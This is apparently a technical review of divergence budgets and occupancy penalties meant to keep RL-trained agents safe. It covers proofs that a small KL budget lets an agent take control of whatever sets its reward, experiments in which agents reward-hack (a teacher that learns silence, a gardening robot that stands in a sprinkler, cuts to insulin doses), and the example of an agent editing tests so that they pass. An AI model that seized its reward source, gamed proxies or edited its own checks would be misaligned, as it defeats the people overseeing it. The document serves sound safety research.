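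The agent can also save its divergence budget for the event, because by the chain rule, copying the base until then adds no divergence. This works whenever the reward doesn't depend on acting soon.

A likelihood-ratio cap kept rare disasters rare when the reference was trustworthy, but it doesn't help much here. In the proof, no sequence of actions becomes more than 2^Δ times as likely as under the base, so the policy satisfies any cap looser than that. Averaging over tasks doesn't cause the problem either, since Cohen and colleagues take the worst case over everything the agent might observe.

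They think this matters because, for a capable enough agent, the surest way to keep reward at its maximum may be to take control of whatever sets the reward and stop people from interfering. If so, a budget larger than Δ ln 2 permits this takeover, even if nobody in the training data would behave that way.

It's less clear how large Δ is. A budget of 20 nats is about 29 bits, or less than four bytes of code, and a search procedure would take more than that in any ordinary programming language. So the theorem doesn't show that a budget of 20 nats would fail. A mean limit of 0.01 nats per token over 100,000 tokens allows 1,000 nats, or about 180 bytes, which is a plausible length for a very terse program. Cohen and colleagues call d small but don't give its value.

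### Why more data helps so little

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound, so training the base on more data doesn't by itself allow a looser budget, even though one would expect it to make the base a closer copy of the people it imitates. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before. The unprecedented events that remain take longer to describe, but they keep occurring, much as an adult still meets new situations, though less simple ones than a baby does.

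According to Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data. The proof uses the event "the history has now reached length T", which first happens at T and takes about K(T) bits to describe. Some enormous numbers, such as 10 to the power of 10 billion, have very short descriptions, and there is always another one that the history has not yet reached.

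The wait for such a moment could be absurdly long, and the proposition doesn't limit it. A weaker version needs no wait. Any number T can be written in about log₂T + 2 log₂log₂T bits with a standard code, so identifying the present moment after ten trillion tokens takes about 54 bits, or 37 nats. Doubling the data adds about one bit to this and at most about one more to the term containing β(h), if the target is rounded suitably, so the bound rises by only about 1.5 nats.

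Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which still meet road conditions that never appeared in their enormous training datasets. They conclude that developers shouldn't aim for ideal Bayesian imitation when they want a reference for a goal-directed agent.

### Would another distance work better?

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Cohen and colleagues show that limiting this distance would be worse than limiting KL, even with a perfectly trustworthy reference. They prove in Theorem 2 that if an agent maximizes its expected reward under such a limit, it makes only reward-maximizing actions more likely than they are under the reference.

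The proof is by contradiction. If the agent had raised the probability of a second-best action, it could move a little of that probability to the best action instead, which would raise its expected reward without increasing its distance from the reference. With a 1% limit on that distance, the agent can follow the administrators on 99% of its runs and carry out the reward-maximizing plan on the rest, even if the administrators would never carry it out. A KL limit rules out anything to which the reference assigns zero probability, but a learned reference assigns zero probability to almost nothing.

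### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model gives it. A model is credible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and the models ranked above it.

| | Compress logs | Delete logs | Ask the administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
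| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Model C | 1.0 | 0 | – |
| Imitator | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

The lowest probabilities add up to only 0.8, and the imitator uses the remaining 0.2 to ask.

Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator as the reference. If the true model is among the credible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the administrator does. Lowering the reference's probabilities can only increase the divergence, so any policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the administrator (Theorem 4). If Model C is the true one, no agent with a finite budget ever deletes the logs. But the budget's other gaps remain, so a disaster the administrator would almost never cause may still happen on a large share of the agent's runs.

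The true model stays credible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, this probability is at least 99.9%. But the true model has to be on the list, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is unrealistic in many settings. The designer also has to estimate w to choose α.

The agent must also be free to refuse to act. If the credible models disagree completely, the imitator gives every action a probability of zero, and any policy that acts has infinite divergence from it. A person then has to step in. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become rare, in the sense that the cubes of the probabilities of asking, summed over all time, have an expected total of at most

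$$|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

where |A| is the number of possible actions. With two actions and the values above, this is about 5 × 10^34. So the theorem would allow the imitator to ask at every one of its first 10^34 steps.

It did much better in a small simulation, where it learned to choose restaurants for a travel agency's three fussy clients. There were about half a million candidate models. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked an average of 487 times, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The theorem's limit for this case is above 10^42. But the true model was among the candidates, and each of its 12 unknown probabilities could take only three values.

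Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted that the number of requests would be manageable in general. In a 2021 discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced the imitator, he imagined N models and N decisions, with each wrong model wrong about a different decision. The imitator then has to ask every time, so the number of requests grows like one over the true model's weight, which could be astronomically small for a model of a human. Cohen agreed about the worst case but found it preposterous in practice, because ordinary observations should eliminate a large share of the wrong models at each step. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an imitator that asks only when the models are split closely enough that malicious ones could have decided the outcome. The number of requests then depends mainly on the ratio of the malicious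 models' total weight to the true model's. Christiano replied that this ratio might also be enormous.

Nobody knows how to compute anything close to this imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards it. However, they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. If every model in the ensemble makes the same mistake, the lowest probability among them is wrong too. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits how far an agent can surpass people.

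A later paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), drops the KL limit and treats novelty as a warning sign. Its agent receives real rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a huge loss, −L. When something simple and unprecedented happens, an ideal Bayesian agent can't rule out that the loss comes next, just as the predictor couldn't rule out a change on New Year's Day. This lowers the agent's expected reward, and a trusted mentor takes over once that expectation reaches −1. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), for some constant C, the agent never triggers the event E before a mentor does. Each extra bit needed to describe a danger therefore doubles the L required. This agent isn't computable either, and it avoids harmless novelties as well as dangerous ones.

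### From ideal predictors to language models

Proposition 1 holds for any base policy, including a language model. The inequality behind Theorem 4 also holds if someone can build a reference that never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do. Theorem 1 is harder to transfer to this setting.

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but Cohen and colleagues defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that a failure there should worry us more as real systems become more careful. Ebtekar and Cohen cite evidence that large neural networks also favour simple explanations. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, denies that any learning method is truly universal. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) is more favourable to the theory, but predicts that practical methods will keep finding new candidate programs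 and so will be only partly Bayesian. The proof, however, needs every twin to be on the list from the start with a known weight, and nothing in the training of a neural network ensures that.

A language model gives every token some probability, but a thousand tokens at 1% each use about 4,600 nats of divergence unless the model picks up the pattern after the first few and begins to predict the rest. This happens with simple patterns, and an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which an agent learned to fall silent, relied on it. It's a conjecture that the same would happen with an elaborate plan for maximizing reward. The short program in the proof finds its plan by an exhaustive search that no language model could carry out, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment didn't test whether such plans count as simple in practice.

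The theorem also assumes a single unbroken history with one budget. If each task starts with an empty context, the base has no record of the agent's earlier switch, so switching again adds more divergence, but the agent also gets a new budget. If the switch takes 35 nats and the budget is 10 nats per task, the agent can still switch on about 30% of its tasks. A penalty may constrain the agent less than a hard limit. At 0.1 units of reward per nat, the penalty for the switch is 3.5 units, whether the agent then collects reward for ten steps or ten thousand.

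Finally, Theorem 1 shows only that such a policy exists, and the agent still has to find it. A divergence of 35 nats means that the base would behave this way about once in 10^15 attempts. This is some comfort if nobody applies RL, and Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject several arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction. Trial and error would also be very unlikely to find such a policy in one step. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines this limit in 400 RL runs on short text puzzles, by calculating beforehand how often the base model's attempts would take a new action and win. RL could still reach the policy in stages if partial versions of it earned some reward, and an agent that plans well might work it out without having tried it. The base also stays fixed during RL,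 so a situation can come up thousands of times in the agent's training and still be new to the base.

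## Controlled experiments: agents trained under a budget or penalty

Proving that a harmful policy fits within a divergence budget doesn't show that RL will find it. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a language model to play a teacher, with a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats of divergence per conversation, and the agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

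Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. RL trained only the teacher's side, with Mixtral itself as the reference policy. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens. A designer might expect this reward to produce an encouraging teacher.

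Developers usually limit divergence by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for every nat. Cohen and colleagues couldn't find a penalty that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything.

They therefore built the limit into the agent. Before each token, the agent chooses what fraction of its remaining budget to use, and the software mixes the agent's preferred probabilities with Mixtral's until the KL at that token matches. It then draws a token and subtracts its log-ratio from the budget. These log-ratios sum to the conversation's log-likelihood ratio, and an agent with no budget left has to copy Mixtral's probabilities. With a budget of 20 nats, no conversation can become more than e^20 times as likely as under Mixtral, unless a single token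 overshoots the limit. This is closer to a likelihood-ratio cap than to a limit on the average, which makes the result more worrying.

The agent, acting as the teacher, can get more reward by staying silent because it is rewarded for every student reply, however short. When the teacher says nothing, the student soon does the same, and the classifier scores each empty reply as neutral (0.5). If an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and an empty one takes 8, a conversation can fit about six ordinary exchanges, for a total reward of at most 6, or 32 empty ones, for a total of 16.

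Most of the divergence falls in the first few replies. After several blank turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so staying silent uses almost no budget. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns, and the divergence came almost entirely at the switch. The 10-nat agents didn't have enough budget to change the spacing or to make silence certain, but they used nearly all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

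The early timing may be partly an effect of the design. At the start of training, the agent is set to use 1/16 of its remaining budget on each token. An agent that kept to this would use 96% of its budget in the first 50 tokens it wrote. Training can change the fraction, but the starting value favours early use. The low divergence of continued silence is stronger evidence, because it depends on Mixtral's predictions.

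Cohen and colleagues trained seven agents, three with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others and they considered it insufficiently optimized. That makes sense if the question is what a well-trained agent does under a budget, but it leaves out the one run in four at 10 nats that didn't reach the high-reward behaviour.

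GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of pairs in which it preferred the first agent named.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The 95% confidence intervals are ±2 to 5 percentage points, which corresponds to about 300 pairs per comparison. But all the transcripts for each budget came from three trained agents, so the intervals reflect little of the variation between training runs. GPT-3.5-turbo is also an old and fairly weak judge, though a judge needs little skill to notice that a teacher isn't answering.

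### Longer conversations with the same budget

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens without raising their budgets. This halves the mean divergence per token, so the longer conversations might be expected to look more like Mixtral's, or at least to contain a smaller share of odd replies.

When the length was doubled from 256 to 512 tokens, empty replies were about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Once the agent has established a pattern of silence, it continues that pattern in the extra 256 tokens. An agent with 10 nats over 256 tokens and one with 20 nats over 512 both have a limit of 0.039 nats per token, yet the second is silent much more of the time. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should consider the total divergence instead of the mean per token.

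The retraining added 3 million steps to the original 6 million, so some of the increase at 20 nats may come from the extra training. Even then, the mean would still fail as a safety measure, because the agents with the lower mean were at least as silent.

The experiment is also relevant to the problem of learned references. Cohen and colleagues infer that the agent, though within 10 nats of Mixtral, is more than 10 nats from the people whose conversations Mixtral learned to predict. If an agent within 10 nats of a reference makes an event certain, that event must have a probability of at least e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000, under the reference. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you."

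This inference is convincing for an agent that is always silent, but the 10-nat agents were silent only some of the time. Persistent silence in half of an agent's conversations would by itself put the agent 10 nats from real teachers only if teachers are persistently silent in fewer than about one in 2 billion conversations. Nobody counted how often such conversations occur in the training data, which may also include blank scripts and worksheets.

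### Comparing summaries as well as tokens

In an online discussion of these results, one reader suggested that an agent's behaviour should look normal at every scale, from single tokens to a high-level summary. A similar idea has helped make image classifiers harder to fool. The silent teacher's tokens soon become easy to predict, but "the teacher ignored the student throughout" would be a strange summary of a lesson. The reader noted that a strange summary might not be improbable, and that somebody would have to test this.

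Summaries can't diverge more than full transcripts if both are compared with the same reference, because of the data-processing inequality. A separate, tighter limit on summaries can still be useful. Suppose a tutoring agent may diverge by 10 nats in its phrasing, which the summaries leave out, but by only 1 nat in its summaries. If the reference ignores the student in 1% of lessons, an agent that always ignores the student diverges by 4.6 nats in its summaries, which exceeds the 1-nat limit.

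Summaries may also help when the reference is a poor imitation of people. Nobody can compute the probability that a real teacher would write a particular 256-token transcript, but researchers could count how many real teachers ignore their students. But a limit on summaries alone would still let an agent reach ordinary outcomes in unusual ways, such as winning a chess game with moves no person would have considered.

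The hard part is choosing what to include in the summary. A one-line summary of a 10,000-token coding task could easily leave out the one command that deleted the backups.

### Penalties on actions and penalties on states

Laidlaw and colleagues compared a penalty on action probabilities with a penalty on occupancy measures, taken over either states alone or state-action pairs. An occupancy penalty can detect that an agent has reached an unusual state, even if every step on the way looked ordinary.

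They tested both on four tasks where optimizing the proxy reward alone does harm:

- In the traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes.
- In a simulated pandemic, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the agent gives insulin. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
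- In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes. If it stands in a sprinkler, all the tomatoes look watered, and the proxy rewards it for this.

A fifth task was ordinary chatbot training with RL from human feedback (RLHF), where the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. A small reward model served as the proxy, and a larger one stood in for the true reward.

The case for penalizing occupancy rests on the theorem that guarantees a true gain when the proxy gain is large enough relative to χ². The proof first rescales both rewards to have mean zero and standard deviation one under the reference, giving P for the proxy and T for the true reward. If their correlation is r, then P − rT is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the reference, it has mean zero and variance 1 − r².

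By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching from the reference's occupancy measure to the agent's raises the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So the unexplained part contributes at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to the proxy gain. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from r times the true gain, and dividing by r gives the theorem.

With χ² = 1, the largest true gain the theorem can guarantee is 0.5 standard deviations when r = 0.8, but only 0.1 when the proxy is weaker, at r = 0.2. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a better policy exists but the theorem cannot guarantee an improvement for any policy. To use the theorem in training, they subtract λ√χ² from the proxy reward, where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²).

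The experiments used both KL and χ² for each kind of penalty. If the agent visits a state 1,000 times as often as the reference does, the log-ratio that KL averages is only 6.9, while χ² averages the ratio itself, which is 1,000.

### Small cuts in insulin

In the diabetes simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues show an agent whose insulin doses are close to the reference's at each step. It tends to give slightly less insulin, which saves money, but the patient's glucose levels are typically far outside the healthy range. The reference rarely lets this happen. They conclude that keeping the agent's actions close to the reference's isn't enough to prevent this.

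This seems to conflict with the data-processing inequality, by which outcomes can't diverge more than trajectories do. The explanation is that their measure of action divergence is a discounted average over steps:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

The discount factor γ, 0.99 in these tasks, gives later steps less weight. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one, so the result can stay tiny while the sum over the trajectory grows.

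If the reference draws each dose from a normal distribution and the agent lowers each dose by a tenth of a standard deviation, the KL is 0.005 nats per step. The discounted average stays at 0.005 nats however long the treatment continues, but the sum reaches 5 nats after 1,000 steps. By then the total dose has fallen by 3.2 times its own standard deviation, so the patient almost certainly receives less insulin than usual. A budget of 0.1 nats for the whole treatment would have limited the expected fall in this total to 0.45 standard deviations.

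The paper's proof that action penalties can't guarantee an improvement relies on the same averaging. In a simplified version, the agent starts in a good state and can move permanently to a bad one that scores higher on the proxy. The reference policy moves with probability 1% at each step and the agent with probability 2%. This raises the discounted share of time spent in the bad state from about half to two thirds. The KL is 0.004 nats per step, or about 0.2 nats in total before the agent moves. If both probabilities are ten times smaller and the discounting is ten times slower, the KL per step falls to 0.0004 nats, but the total KL and the change in outcomes stay about the same.

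Continuing in this way can make the average as small as the proof requires, but not the sum. A limit on the sum wouldn't guarantee an improvement either, but it would limit how far the agent's outcomes could move. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report the sum for any of their agents, so the agent in the diabetes simulator may have had a large trajectory KL.

But averaging can't fully explain why action penalties did badly in training. The training objective averages the reward in the same way as the penalty, so using sums for both would only multiply the objective by a constant. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried 14 weights for the KL penalty in the diabetes simulator, from 0.00003 to 0.6, and none produced an agent better than the reference. Weak penalties allowed the harmful savings, and strong ones prevented any useful change. A plausible reason is that helpful and harmful dosing changes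 use similar amounts of action divergence, but only the harmful ones lead to unfamiliar glucose levels.

### Results on the five tasks

For each penalty, the table gives the median and standard deviation of the true reward across five training runs at that penalty's best weight. Higher rewards are better, and the traffic and diabetes scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | RLHF | Gridworld |
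|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action χ² | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 6.24 ± 0.09 |
| Action KL | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 16.81 ± 0.27 | 6.33 ± 0.11 |
| State χ² | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | – | 9.07 ± 0.06 |
| State KL | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | – | 7.07 ± 0.11 |
| State-action χ² | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | – | 9.17 ± 0.11 |
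| State-action KL | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | – | 6.86 ± 0.17 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 9.16 ± 0.80 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |
| True reward | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −2.65 ± 0.83 | −43.4 ± 0.8 | – | 8.54 ± 0.12 |

Without a penalty, all five tasks went badly wrong. Almost any well-tuned penalty, including the action penalties, prevented the worst of this. So the main advantage of occupancy penalties is that they allow more improvement over the reference.

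Occupancy penalties have the largest advantage in the gridworld, where the best one scored 9.17, compared with 6.33 for the best action penalty and 8.54 for training directly on the true reward. In the diabetes simulator, the best occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the gain from training on the true reward, and the action penalties achieved none of it. In the pandemic task, the best occupancy penalty, which used KL instead of χ², achieved only 21% of that gain. In the traffic task, the action penalties did nearly as well as the best occupancy penalty, and the state χ² penalty barely improved on the reference. Overall, the results favour occupancy penalties, but the designer has to choose the right version for each task.

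The medians can also hide failures. With the state KL penalty in traffic, the median of −1.34 looks fine, but the standard deviation is 22.6. If one run in five blocked the on-ramps as badly as an agent with no penalty, the spread would be almost exactly this large. Similarly, in RLHF, GPT-4o-mini compared the trained chatbots with the reference. Those trained with KL won between 11.9% and 53.8% of comparisons, depending on the run, while those trained with χ² won between 52.0% and 54.0%. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the 11.9% to one run that exploited its reward model.

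Designers would also have trouble choosing the weight. The table shows the weights that gave the best true reward, which a designer normally can't measure. Of the seven weights tried for state-action χ² in the diabetes simulator, only three did better than the reference. The agent trained with the strongest penalty scored −113.3, below the reference's −72.6. By the theorem, an agent that loses true reward under a penalty this strong must also score worse on the penalized objective than one that copies the reference. So unless the reported scores differ much from the discounted rewards in the theorem, either the training or the estimate of χ² must have failed.

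### Estimating occupancy, and missing a single step

Tasks of this size are too large for calculating χ² between occupancy measures directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell the agent's states and actions from the reference's. For a given state and action, a perfect discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's visit frequency to the reference's. Their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), alternates between training the discriminator on fresh trajectories and training the agent on the proxy reward minus a penalty based on the discriminator's output.

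In the diabetes simulator, the estimated log-ratios agreed well with the exact ones. No such check is reported for the other tasks. Training crashed unless the penalty for any single step was limited. In the pandemic task, this limit was 0.1 units of reward. Raising or lowering the limits tenfold made little difference to the results, but these tasks reward steady behaviour over many steps. A fixed limit on the penalty might matter much more if the danger were one disastrous step.

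Occupancy measures are averages over time, so they can dilute a single decisive action. Suppose an agent always makes a payment during a 10,000-step task, and the reference makes it in 1% of tasks. With equal weight on every step, the payment takes up one step in 10,000 for the agent and one in a million for the reference. The payment adds only about 0.01 to χ² and 0.0004 nats to the occupancy KL, although the trajectory KL is at least 4.6 nats. If the reference makes the payment in only one in a million tasks, the payment adds about 100 to χ² but still only about 0.001 nats to the occupancy KL.

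These figures assume that later states don't record the payment. If the state includes the account balance, every later step looks unusual too, and the divergence can be much larger. What an occupancy penalty detects therefore depends on what the designer includes in the state.

One natural choice of state for a language model is everything written so far. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the occupancy KL is then the discounted sum of the per-token KLs, without the factor 1 − γ. Without discounting, this sum is the trajectory KL. Their proof assumes a deterministic environment, but the result also holds for tools with random outputs if the history includes those outputs, because the environment's probabilities cancel as they do in the chain rule.

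Discounting gives late tokens almost no weight in the sum. At γ = 0.99, the thousandth token has about 0.00004 times the weight of the first, so an agent could make an irreversible choice there with almost no effect on the penalty. An occupancy penalty on a language-model agent therefore adds something new only if the designer describes the state more simply, such as by which files exist or who has received money.

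### When no penalty weight works

An occupancy penalty can succeed only if the harmful shortcut is sufficiently further from the reference than the desired improvement is. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) checks this condition in several gridworlds by comparing three policies: a safe starting policy, one trained on the true reward, and one that exploits the observed reward. For each of ten training runs, it looks for a penalty weight that would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two, and in many cases no such weight exists.

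Suppose that the safe policy earns 10 points of observed reward at zero divergence, the good policy earns 14 at a divergence of 2, and the exploiting policy earns 30 at a divergence of 6. The good policy beats the safe one only if the penalty weight is below 2, since a higher weight subtracts more than the 4 points it gained. It beats the exploiting policy only if the weight is above 4, because the penalty on 4 extra units of divergence must exceed a 16-point lead, so no weight makes the good policy score highest.

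This test is narrower than the one by Laidlaw and colleagues because it ranks three fixed policies and doesn't train an agent on the penalized reward. Such training might find a fourth policy that improves a little and does no harm. But if an exploit earns enough reward, a penalty weight that excludes it also excludes the full improvement. This is a concern for agents whose exploits earn high reward and lead to ordinary-looking states, such as a test suite that passes because the agent edited the tests.

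### From small simulations to agents with tools

None of the agents trained by Cohen and colleagues or Laidlaw and colleagues could run a command or send a payment. The teacher wrote only text, in conversations of at most 512 tokens. Mixtral was nearly state-of-the-art when Cohen and colleagues used it in 2024 but is far behind current models. The chatbot in the RLHF task had only 1.4 billion parameters, and the other agents were small networks trained for a single simulator.

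It's hard to say which way stronger models would change the results. A better predictor might give a lower initial probability to a teacher ignoring a student, so starting the pattern would use more of the budget. It might also recognize the pattern sooner, so continuing it would use less. Stronger RL would probably be better at finding whatever the budget allows.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the framework and on ORPO. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests models in a setting closer to that of real agents, where they use tools in multi-step tasks to process data, reconstruct files and improve a program's performance. It compares sibling models to study how RL affects exploitation, but the defence it evaluates is making the environment harder to exploit.

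Nobody seems to have published a replication of the teacher experiment, or a test of a hard divergence budget or an occupancy penalty on agents that use tools, though little-known work may exist. A useful test would train the same agent under several total budgets and task lengths, and record the KL at each token and how often the agent takes a specified irreversible action.

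## Measurements: where trained language models differ from their base models

Ordinary RL training also provides evidence, because researchers can compare a model before and after training and find the tokens where the two versions differ. Most of these measurements use maths problems, where a program rewards the model if its final answer is right. The most detailed comparison is *Sparse but Critical*, by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba.

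### Comparing two models on the same text

The team compared Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, with two RL-trained versions of it. One was trained with DAPO, a method with no KL penalty, and the other with SimpleRL, which restricts changes more tightly. Each trained model wrote 32 answers to every problem in AIME 2024, an American math competition for strong high-school students. The team then fed these answers to the base model and compared its next-token probabilities with the trained model's at every position.

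They used the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which measures how far each model is from the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RL}} \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi_{\text{base}} + \pi_{\text{RL}})$$

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so a few extreme tokens can't dominate an average. For the same reason, it doesn't show how much of a KL divergence budget a token uses. If an agent always makes a choice that the reference model makes 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 4.6 nats and the JS divergence is 0.67. If the reference model makes that choice one time in a million, the KL divergence triples to 13.8 nats, but the JS divergence only rises to 0.69.

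The main figures also leave out unlikely tokens. The models sampled only from the most likely tokens that together reach 70% probability, and the team computed the divergence on these shortened lists. If the base model gives a token 75% probability and the trained model gives it 99%, both lists contain only that token. The measured divergence is then zero, although the full KL is about 0.24 nats if there is only one other token. The team repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions and found much the same pattern, so the shortened lists don't explain the main result.

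### Most positions barely change

The divergence between the trained and base models was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Both methods give every token in an answer the same credit for the result, so the reward doesn't direct the changes to particular tokens, and DAPO also had no KL penalty. Useful training therefore concentrated its changes at a minority of positions even though neither method explicitly required it.

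The changes also became more concentrated during training. In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, divergence grew faster at the most affected 1% and 5% of positions than elsewhere.

On average, the divergence was highest at the start of an answer, fell in the middle and rose slightly at the end. The team links the early changes to the choice of approach and the late ones to formatting and deciding when to stop. Individual answers varied widely, with large changes scattered throughout. The affected tokens included common words such as "the", terms used in reasoning, and pieces of equations. The same word could have a high divergence in one place and almost none in another.

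Fine-tuning the same base model on 42,000 examples from a dataset built with another model, DeepSeek-R1, changed far more positions than RL did, with higher divergence throughout the answers. This is likely because a model copying another's solutions must also learn its style, whereas RL reinforces answers the model already writes.

Divergences "near zero" at each position can still add up over a long answer. For two similar distributions, the KL is about four times the JS divergence. If the unaffected 83% of a 4,000-token answer had an average JS divergence of 0.001, those positions would contribute about 13 nats of KL, nearly enough to raise three commands from 1% probability to certainty. The paper doesn't report the trajectory KL for either model, so it's unclear how much of the total comes from the few positions with large changes.

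Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, found similar sparsity in four other pairs of models, trained with two different RL algorithms. Each base model answered problems from MATH-500, a standard maths test, always choosing its most likely token. The RL-trained model's most likely token was different at only 1% to 4% of positions. This measure doesn't count changes in probability that leave the most likely token the same, so it would be small even if training had shifted many probabilities slightly.

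### Swapping a few dozen tokens

A large difference in token probabilities doesn't necessarily affect the answer. To test whether the differences mattered here, the Qwen team had one model write the answer and let the other choose a token only where the JS divergence between them exceeded a threshold. The first model then continued from that token. The team ran the experiment in both directions, putting RL-chosen tokens into the base model's answers and base-chosen tokens into the RL model's answers.

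The table gives the average number of tokens per answer that had to change before accuracy roughly matched that of the model supplying the replacement tokens. It leaves out swaps where both models chose the same token.

| Test | Tokens supplied by | Tokens changed | Share of answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
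| AIME 2024 | Base, into SimpleRL | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | Base, into DAPO | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | Base, into SimpleRL | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | Base, into DAPO | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

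Using 38 tokens from SimpleRL tripled the base model's accuracy on AIME 2024, and using 29 tokens from the base model removed SimpleRL's entire gain. DAPO improved the base model more than SimpleRL did, and both recovering and removing its gain took many more tokens.

The informative result is how few tokens were needed to match the other model's accuracy. Matching it is unsurprising in itself, because with a threshold of zero the procedure would use the other model's choice wherever the two models differed, and so reproduce that model. When the team put DAPO's choices at random positions as a control, accuracy rose much more slowly.

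The team also proves a bound for a version of the experiment that uses KL to decide when to swap tokens. If the threshold is ε nats, the trajectory KL from the mixed model to the model supplying the swapped tokens is at most ε times the expected number of tokens not swapped. With a threshold of 0.05 over 1,000 tokens, this allows up to 50 nats, which is too loose to predict the mixed model's accuracy, so the accuracy has to be measured experimentally.

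Akgül and colleagues ran a similar test and report that the swaps reproduced the RL model's accuracy exactly. Their setup almost guarantees this, because both models always used their most likely token and the RL model's token replaced the base model's wherever the two differed. The result is practically the RL model's own answer. In a more convincing second test, they used the RL model's token wherever the base model was uncertain, without checking whether the two models' tokens differed. This applied to 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. The resulting accuracy matched the RL model's for one pair of models, came close for another, and was clearly higher than the base model's for the other two.

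In the Qwen team's experiment, accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased. The first few swaps had a measurable effect, but no small group of tokens accounted for the whole gain. This suggests that the improvement in maths depends on dozens or hundreds of choices, compared with the three commitments in the 10,000-token example.

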